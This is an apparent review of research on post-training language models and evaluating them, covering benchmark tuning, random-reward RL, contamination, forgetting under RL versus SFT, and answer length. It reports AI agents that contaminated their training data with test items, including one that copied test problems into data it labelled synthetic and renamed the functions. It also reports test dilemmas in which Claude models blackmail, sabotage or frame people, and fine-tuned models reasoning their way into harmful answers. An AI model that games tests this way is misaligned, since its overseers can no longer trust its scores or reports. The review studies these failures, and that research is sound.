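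|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| HealthBench, easy subset | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
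| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 had the best average of any agent in the original round, but it was less than half the official assistants' average. The exception was function calling, where agents beat two of the official assistants. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, which Hugging Face had tuned for tool use. Rank and colleagues count a third win, 33% against 31% on GPQA, but GPQA has only 448 questions, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

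These wins show how far a model tuned for one narrow skill can outscore a more generally useful one. The agent could ignore everything except function calls, while Google had to produce one model that could chat, write code, work in many languages and refuse dangerous requests. The wins therefore don't show that ten hours of an agent's work can replace a laboratory's post-training.

The table's second column gives scores for a base model that sees a few solved examples in its prompt, with no training and without the usual chat formatting. Its average is 18.1. On five of the seven benchmarks, the models Opus 4.6 trained scored at most a point higher than this baseline, and most of their overall lead came from function calling. However, Opus 4.6's HumanEval average is unfairly low because runs flagged for cheating received the base model's score, and 8 of its 12 flags were on HumanEval.

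An automatic judge raised 23 such flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times in the training data. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data it labeled synthetic, and in one case added a suffix to the function names. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test items because the public dataset stores them under the name "train". The same agent scored 89% on BFCL. That run should be clean, since a flagged run receives the base model's score, but the judge can miss cases.

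Some of the cases that Rank and colleagues flag as contamination are closer to ordinary practice. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those failures, and Kimi K2.5 wrote health questions to match HealthBench's themes and grading criteria. The Tülu 3 team worked from IFEval's list of constraints rather than from individual failed questions, which is a real but modest difference.

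Agents have improved quickly since March. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average score of 36.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 for its own system, in which several agents draw on a library of over 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time. Both beat the official assistants only on function calling. The gap is widest in creative writing, where TrainExplorer's models average 34.7 and the official assistants average 70.2.

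### Raising math scores with random rewards

In the experiments described so far, scores rose because models had practiced something related to the test. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning could raise a math score even when rewards were given at random. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random added 21.4, and rewarding particular wrong answers added 24.1. Rewarding the model for putting anything in the box reserved for the final answer added 13.8.

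The same false rewards almost never improved Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse, so the effect depends on what a model learned in pre-training.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are good, but GRPO can still move the model in a consistent direction because it clips, or limits, each update. Suppose the limit is 20% either way. While a token's probability stays within 20% of its old value, pushes from random rewards cancel out on average. Below that range the average push is upward, and above it the average push is downward. A token that starts at 0.85 can't rise above the range, because the upper end would be 1.02, so only the upward push remains. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave the range in either direction, so it gets little net push. Training therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already very likely. When Shao and colleagues removed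 the clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

The researchers argue that the training brought out an existing skill. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with false rewards pushed the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, while the same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. But the coding habit can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python.

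In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the test problems leaked into Qwen's pre-training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen model, both completed 0%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly from the first 60% alone.

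The leak is beyond reasonable doubt. Wu and colleagues tested whether it caused the gains by training the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's results, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones ruined its performance.

This is good evidence for memorization, but the two tests differ in more than age. The new problems are long calculations with many decimal places, where a habit of writing unexecuted Python may help less than on competition problems. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because it consists of competition problems that also postdate the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding something other than the correct answer changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, far less than on MATH-500. The smaller changes fit the memorization account, although AIME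 2025 has only 30 questions and they are harder than those in MATH-500.

Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a recovery of lost performance. The official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, sharply lowered the base model's score, and reinforcement learning mostly restored it to its level without the template.

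Memory, a coding habit and adaptation to the template could all have contributed, but nobody has cleanly measured how much each did. Both groups agree that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", as Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of their paper. A developer who sees a large gain from a new training method on one Qwen model should repeat the run with random rewards, and then with another family of models. If random rewards do nearly as well, the new method probably accounts for little of the gain.

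### What practice can reveal

People usually defend practice on a test format by saying that it lets a model show what it can already do. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organizers allowed everyone to train that way rather than banning it.

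The evidence supports this defense well for MMLU. Without practice, the older models needed about 10²² computing operations in pre-training to do better than guessing. After 64,000 practice questions, models with roughly a twentieth of that compute could do so. Pre-training compute also explained 95% of the variation in scores between models after practice, up from 63%. Before any practice, the older models matched the newer ones in the cloze format, so they already had comparable knowledge that the multiple-choice format was hiding.

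The defense is weaker for math. On GSM8K, adding solved examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of PostTrainBench's base models from 20.4% to 45.0%, and performance up to that level could plausibly reflect ability they already had. TrainExplorer's training raised it to 78.5%. The remaining 33 points could come from better arithmetic, from shortcuts that work only on GSM8K's style of problem, or from both, and the score doesn't show which. Factory-GSM shows that such shortcuts are a real possibility when the practice closely resembles the test.

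So a developer who wants to use this defense should first check that the gain persists when the format or setting changes. Even then, the gain may not carry over to different tasks. A user who asks about a chemical reaction won't supply four options, so a model's improved skill at choosing between them doesn't help.

### Why leaderboards encourage practice

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen et al., 2026) models benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's designer first chooses the rules of evaluation, and developers then simultaneously decide how much to spend on raising their scores. Each model has a true quality that nobody observes directly, and this spending raises its score without changing that quality. The paper examines whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

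Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks lead to games with no such equilibrium. In an invented example, two models would score 70 and 69 without special preparation, each extra point costs 1 unit, and first place is worth 5. The developer of the weaker model can take first place by spending slightly more than 1. Its rival then does best by spending a little too, and both keep raising their spending until first place is no longer worth the cost to one of them, which stops spending. The other can then spend less, which makes it worthwhile for the developer that stopped to start again.

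Under tune-before-test, the game has only one equilibrium, in which the models rank by their true quality. If the evaluator's training already gives every model nearly all the benefit of practice, a developer has little reason to add more. In the example, neither developer would add any, and the better model would win, 70 to 69.

The proof holds under conditions that Chen and colleagues call mild, but applying it to real leaderboards requires stronger assumptions. One is that models can be ranked on a single measure of quality, although one model may write better code and another better letters. Another is that giving all models the same training cancels out the effects of earlier preparation. It nearly did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments with practice, but it may not cancel out the benefit of leaked answers, which partly survived further training in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

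The evaluator also has to train every model, which most companies with closed models don't allow, and pay for the training. Training the 56 base models and their variants took Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 400 for running the tests. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for the same type of GPU, the training would cost $25,000 to $30,000. The resulting ranking applies to the models after this extra training. That suits someone choosing a base model to adapt, but someone choosing a finished assistant will use it as released.

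## Testing whether gains carry over to other tasks

A model that improves at math in every format may not improve at anything else, and may even get worse. To test this, researchers train copies of one base model on the same questions by different methods. They then score each copy, and the original base model, on tests similar to the training and on tests far from it. For math training, a similar test might use new competition problems, and a distant one might use questions about a short story. The copies share a base model because two released models with different training methods usually differ in size and data as well. Researchers also score the base model because 42% on a distant test could be a gain or a large loss, depending on its starting score.

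### Losses after training on benchmark data alone

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment with only one training method. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on MMLU's official training set, which consists of multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. They call this a form of leakage, although the model was trained only on the test task, not on the test questions.

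The model's MMLU score rose from 43.0 to 51.6, but its GSM8K score fell from 13.0 to 2.4, and its score on CoQA, which asks for short free-form answers about a passage, fell from 25.9 to 0. The CoQA score is probably 0 because of the answer format, since a model that has learned to reply with an option letter gets every free-form question wrong, however well it understands the passage. On C3, a multiple-choice Chinese reading test, the score rose from 37.7 to 78.1, although the model had seen very little Chinese.

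Zhou and colleagues also trained the model on the training sets of all their benchmarks at once and tested it on other tasks. Its pass@10 on HumanEval fell from 26.8 to 8.5. On XSum, a summarization test, its score for overlap with the reference summaries fell from 8.67 to 0.25. Ordinary instruction tuning afterward almost closed the gap in summarization (8.55, against 8.64 for a model without the benchmark training) but not in code (20.7 against 28.7). However, the training data contained only benchmark questions, and no developer would prepare an assistant that way.

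### Math training by imitation and by reinforcement

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared three ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. They trained one copy by SFT on solutions with long chains of reasoning and another on solutions written with the larger model's thinking mode off. They trained a third copy by reinforcement learning (RL), using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers.

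| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Math** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
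| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised all twelve scores, although the 0.8-point change on IFEval is too small to count as an improvement. SFT on long reasoning raised five scores and lowered seven, including all four in the non-reasoning group. The paper gives the RL model's average for "other reasoning" as 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0, which is still 5.7 points higher than the better SFT model's average.

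HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual content from made-up content, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Losing that ability therefore can't fully explain a score of 2.3%. Most of the model's responses were probably in a form the grader didn't accept, perhaps because the model began reasoning at length where the test expected a plain answer. That is still a fault for users, but it differs from forgetting facts and is probably easier to fix.

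### Working out the Transferability Index

To summarize how far math gains spread, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. They first calculate the relative gain on each benchmark, (new score − base score) / base score, and average it within each group. The index for a group is then

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in math).

The RL model's AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 328%, and its average relative gain on the four math benchmarks was 176%. Its relative gains on the non-reasoning tests were 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval, an average of 52%. The index is the ratio of the two averages, 52/176, or 29%. For the SFT model with long reasoning, the same calculation gives −65/157, or −41%.

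Most of the RL model's 29% comes from CoQA, where an 18-point gain nearly tripled the base model's score of 10.0. Without CoQA, the average non-reasoning gain is 8% and the index falls to about 5%. The RL model kept its non-reasoning skills, but there is little sign that math training improved them.

Dividing by the math gain also makes the size of the index misleading. The SFT model trained with thinking off has an index of −250%, compared with −41% for the model trained on long reasoning, even though it lost less on the non-reasoning tests (45% on average, compared with 65%). Its index is worse only because its math improved so little. The sign of the index is informative, but comparisons of size between models should use the scores themselves.

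The index for "other reasoning" doesn't distinguish the methods. The paper reports 79.6% for RL and 68.6% for SFT on long reasoning, but the scores in its table give about 84% and 86%. Both methods' figures come mostly from ACPBench, where every method raised a very low starting score to 65 or more. The coding scores are better evidence that RL's gains carried over further, since RL gained 10.9 points on coding, while SFT on long reasoning lost 7.8.

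Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models that other groups had released. All nine SFT models have a negative non-reasoning index, but only one of the six RL models does, DAPO-Qwen-32B. However, seven of the SFT models started from assistants that already followed instructions well and so had more to lose, while all the RL models started from base models. Another controlled pair is more convincing. Both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the same 232,000 questions on many subjects, and the index was −57% for SFT and 39% for RL.

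### Why reinforcement learning may disturb a model less

One proposed explanation is that RL changes a model's outputs less than imitation does. On IFEval prompts, which are unrelated to math, Huan and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the base model of 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for the SFT model trained with thinking off. For a prompt requesting a resignation email, the RL model's ranking of possible next tokens differed from the base model's at 14 tokens, while an SFT model's differed at 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which fit a math solution but not a resignation email.

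Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trace this to where the training answers come from. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, using one correct wording in 60% of its answers and two others in 10% each. If RL only removes the wrong answers, the three wordings end up at 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, and the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. If SFT instead trains the model to copy a teacher that always uses one of the 10% wordings, accuracy is also 100%, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, RL converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model.

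Researchers trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with varied settings. At similar scores on the new task, the RL copies kept more of their earlier abilities. KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's outputs on the new task had shifted from the original model's, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment that was easier to control. Models trained with SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model forgot no more than those trained with RL, so the answers themselves seem to matter more than the training formula.

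In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen assistants. RL caused less forgetting than SFT on every kind of task they tried. The KL penalty that many RL recipes include does not seem to be the main reason, since removing it made little difference in most cases. SFT on correct answers that the model wrote before training still caused forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially, and this takes less compute than generating them at every step, as RL does.

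The evidence about internal representations is weaker. Huan and colleagues measured how far a model's average internal state moved during training. On non-reasoning tasks, it moved nearly the same distance for RL (36.9 units) and SFT on long reasoning (38.2 units), even though the RL model improved and the SFT model lost more than half its average score. For the SFT model trained with thinking off, it moved 113.7 units, but the score fell less. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, changes in internal activations explained only about half the variation in forgetting.

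Damage to circuits, the internal components that a task depends on, may be a finer and better measure of forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tracks this damage in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions. RL preserved more circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly with RL, so it may have forgotten less partly because it had learned less.

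### How much depends on the training settings

Huan and colleagues used one group of settings for each method, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that such choices cause much of the forgetting that researchers blame on SFT. They used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, once with settings that maximized the tool-use score and once with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The second run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities.

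They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the worst SFT forgetting, a Llama model trained on MMLU. With different settings, including smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate for SFT, but those runs missed the target score. The smaller batches may explain the difference, because they give the model more updates in the same number of passes through the data.

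Training on the model's own outputs still had an advantage on one task, bar exam questions. When Joshi and colleagues trained on these, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a copy that has seen the example solution corrects it. The two methods did about equally well on science questions and tool use. So SFT can avoid most forgetting on some tasks, but its settings have to be chosen more carefully.

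Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities. For SFT on the science questions, choosing by the new score alone gained 2.2 more points on that task but lost 7.1 elsewhere. Testing just three benchmarks (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choices as testing all nine abilities. Two of the three require the model to write an answer, which matters because most of the losses were in written answers, code and refusals. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a developer who checked only those would miss most of the losses.

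Training time also matters. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model and teacher as Huan and colleagues, with about 20,000 math problems. One pass through the data again produced a large math gain and a loss on IFEval. Ren, Wang and colleagues then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way.

| Measure | Base model | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
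|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 14.8 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 59.6 | 68.9 |
| HaluEval | 54.7 | 50.6 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| Tokens per IFEval answer | 3,700 | 28,200 | 7,900 | 3,900 |

At step 20, the model's replies to simple instructions averaged 28,200 tokens, close to the 32,768 limit, so many probably never finished. The model had picked up the length of the teacher's reasoning before learning to use it well. As training went on, the answers became shorter and the scores recovered.

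Short training probably doesn't fully explain the losses in the earlier study. Huan and colleagues trained for roughly 140 steps with larger batches and ended with an IFEval score of 42.3, while Ren and colleagues' model had already recovered to 63.5 at step 160. The same base model scored 35.7 on HaluEval in one study and 54.7 in the other, so the two groups also graded differently. Some of the reported forgetting may come from how the graders handled long answers.

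The recovery also depended on the training data and the model. When Ren and colleagues replaced the teacher's solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, the final scores were 52.8 on IFEval and 20.4 on LiveCodeBench, both well below the base model's. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the long solutions, and InternLM2.5-20B ended below its starting score on IFEval. Safety got worse in all three larger models. After training on long math reasoning, the 14B model's reasoning often justified answering harmful requests, for instance by claiming that the answer was "for educational purposes". An automatic search found this kind of reasoning in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3%. A developer who checked only the scores in the table would have missed this, because all four ended above the base model's.

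Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO using the same questions and the same number of updates. SFT did better on math and other reasoning, and the results on general abilities were mixed. The comparison didn't equalize total computation, so it doesn't show that SFT is the better method. But together with the results of Joshi and colleagues, it does show that it's too simple to say imitation causes forgetting and reinforcement doesn't. RL has preserved more of a model's existing abilities in most direct comparisons, but the effects of either method still need to be measured on the particular model being trained.

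### Training for a test of behavior

Developers can also train a model for a test of its behavior. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced its rate of misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

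The researchers then tried training on chats much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but takes no action itself. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well on the test as up to 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Using data unlike the test was not enough by itself, because the quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's principles, and without that step the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

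Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. Still, it illustrates Kutasov and colleagues' concern that after training on cases like the test, a developer can no longer rely on a good result to show that the wider problem is gone.

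### Why scores rise together across models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even though training for one test can leave other abilities unchanged or worse. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. For pairs from different categories, such as math and coding, the median was still 0.68.

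Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, which looks like a single general ability. If there is one, a developer who raises a model's math score by improving that ability should also get better writing and coding.

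The same analysis describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern. Claude models of the time were strong at tasks that involve operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced math, which fits what Anthropic was known to be working on.

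Correlation across models can't show what happens when a developer tunes one model for one test. Students who are good at math tend to be good at history, but extra algebra drills won't necessarily raise a student's history grade. Models also differ in size, training compute and age, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate strongly for this reason. Some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT raised one model's AIME 2024 score from 13 to 52 and lowered its IFEval score from 69 to 42. Adding that model to a comparison spanning six years would barely change the correlation between the two benchmarks.

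Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general pattern. Outsiders have trouble doing this when a model's training data are secret, because they can't tell what would be unusual for that model. The developer can use its knowledge of the training data to choose a test very different from anything the model was trained on.

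## Measuring changes in answer style

A model can become more tiresome to use while keeping its scores on every other test. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct response whether it is one word or three pages long. Exam tuning has shortened answers in some cases and lengthened them in others, depending largely on what the grader accepts and on the example answers that developers collect to suit it.

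### Curt replies from short-answer data

The clearest cases of curt replies come from models that answer questions about images. The standard exams for these models, called visual question answering (VQA) benchmarks, mostly require one word, a short phrase or an option letter. If the correct answer is listed as "yellow", a strict grader may reject "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." VQA training sets therefore consist largely of very short answers, and a model trained to imitate them can learn to give short answers to all kinds of questions.

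Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, give an example from InstructBLIP, an earlier model trained on both VQA data and conversations. When a user showed it a strange picture and wrote "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail", it replied "yes". Liu and colleagues blame the training prompts, whose bare question-and-answer form didn't indicate how long the answer should be. InstructBLIP's developers had also trained only the part that connects the image to the language model, and it may have been too small to control answer length.

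Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the short-answer questions used to train their own model, LLaVA-1.5, so that it could learn to be brief when asked: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." Given the same request to explain in detail, LLaVA-1.5 wrote a paragraph about a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car.

The scores show less than the examples do. MME consists of yes/no questions, while MM-Vet tests conversation about images, with GPT-4 grading the answers.

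| Training data | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With VQA data added | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| With VQA data and the format sentence | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

The format sentence raised the exam score by 127 points, but the conversation score fell by 1.4, which may be noise. Adding VQA data without the sentence hadn't lowered the conversation score, so these figures don't show that adding the sentence improved conversation. The evidence is stronger that LLaVA-1.5 learned to follow format instructions in general. When told to reply "Unanswerable" if a photo didn't contain the answer, it did so on 67.8% of the unanswerable questions, up from 11.1%, although its training included no such instruction.

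Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in *Cambrian-1* and call it the "answer machine phenomenon". Their model did well on VQA benchmarks but gave curt replies in conversation. They also added format instructions to the short-answer training questions. Benchmark scores stayed the same, and they report that conversation improved dramatically, but support this with sample replies rather than a measurement.

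Training on short-answer data seems to have changed the model's default answer length more than its ability to converse. Tong and colleagues suspected that the model had forgotten how to converse, but in their own examples, the model trained without format instructions could still write longer answers when the user pressed for them. A default is easier to repair than a lost ability, but a user who gets a one-word reply may not realize that the model can do better.

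### Long reasoning on simple questions

A grader that checks only the final number doesn't penalize length, and writing out the steps helps a model solve hard problems. Developers of math models therefore collect long worked solutions, which can teach a model to write out steps when nobody needs them. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's phi-4 was trained on many step-by-step solutions, so it sometimes gives "long elaborate answers even for simple problems", which could make it tedious to use. The report gives no figures for how often this happens or how long the answers are.

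Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, found that early reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on average than conventional models to answer "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", or about 20 times as many. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem 13 times in all, including once in binary and once in Roman numerals.

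The extra length helped more on harder problems. The table compares two conventional models with two reasoning models on ASDIV, a set of elementary school word problems, and on MATH-500.

| Model | ASDIV accuracy | ASDIV tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6 | 166 | 75.4 | 553 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 96.3 | 213 | 86.8 | 593 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9 | 742 | 93.0 | 2,408 |
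| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1 | 845 | 96.4 | 2,704 |

DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many tokens as the Qwen math model on the elementary problems and scored 0.8 points higher. On MATH-500, it used four to five times as many and scored 9.6 points higher. But the models also differ in size and training data, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) removed that problem by testing the same models with reasoning switched on and off. One of its simple questions is how long a 1-meter steel rod is in centimeters. The hard questions are puzzles and competition math.

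| Model | Simple, reasoning off | Simple, reasoning on | Reasoning tokens per simple question | Hard, reasoning off | Hard, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 1,588 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 1,632 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 706 | 32.1 | 58.3 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reasoning on simple questions doesn't improve performance, but their figures show some benefit, with Claude Sonnet 4's error rate falling from 2.6% to 0.7%. Their choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast between simple questions and puzzles. They kept a simple question only if another model, answering without a reasoning mode, matched the answer key all eight times, which left little room for improvement. They kept a type of puzzle only if a small reasoning model clearly beat a large model with reasoning off. Even so, 1,600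 tokens is excessive for converting meters to centimeters.

### Hidden reasoning and visible length in current models

Most assistants keep their reasoning separate from the answer, so a user may never read those 1,600 tokens. The user still has to wait for them, and a developer using the model through an API may have to pay for them. OpenAI, for instance, bills reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026).

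Some newer models reason much less by default. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which asked models short questions about social behavior, GPT-5 at default settings reasoned on every call, with a median of 320 tokens, while GPT-5.4 didn't reason on any. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a median of 294 tokens even with its thinking budget at the minimum. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents operating a computer, Claude Opus 5 skipped reasoning on 76% of its steps even at high effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94 reasoning tokens per step. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because a step in a computer task is more complex than a trivial sum. Open models often default to their highest effort setting, so some of their overthinking may come from the setting rather than the training.

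Visible answers can be too long for other reasons. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a brief reply, such as "Who wrote 1984?" For each prompt, they wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many characters the model's reply went beyond it:

excess = max(0, length of the reply − length of the shortest sufficient answer).

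Each model's score is the average of its median excess on three kinds of prompt: vague or empty messages, factual questions and one-line coding tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 without reasoning and 89.8 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score, 22.7. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it answered in one word, while DeepSeek-V3.2 added a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter.

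Borisov and colleagues suspect that preference tuning made the answers longer, because human raters and judge models often rate longer answers higher, but they didn't test this. A wordy reply to a simple question is therefore weak evidence that a developer tuned a model too heavily for exam-style benchmarks.

### How the reward changes length during training

Rewarding a model for correct answers can make its answers longer or shorter. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning of R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without example answers, grew steadily longer during training. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that answers from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during training on coding problems, possibly because shorter answers were more likely to finish before the token limit. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), the same kind of training lengthened the answers of an initially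 very terse Gemma model and shortened those of initially repetitive Qwen math models. A simple explanation for these results is that training shifts answers toward whatever length helps the model reach a correct answer within the limit.

The training method itself can bias answer length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a finding that GRPO artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The original version of GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer evenly among its tokens. Each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer therefore gets half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

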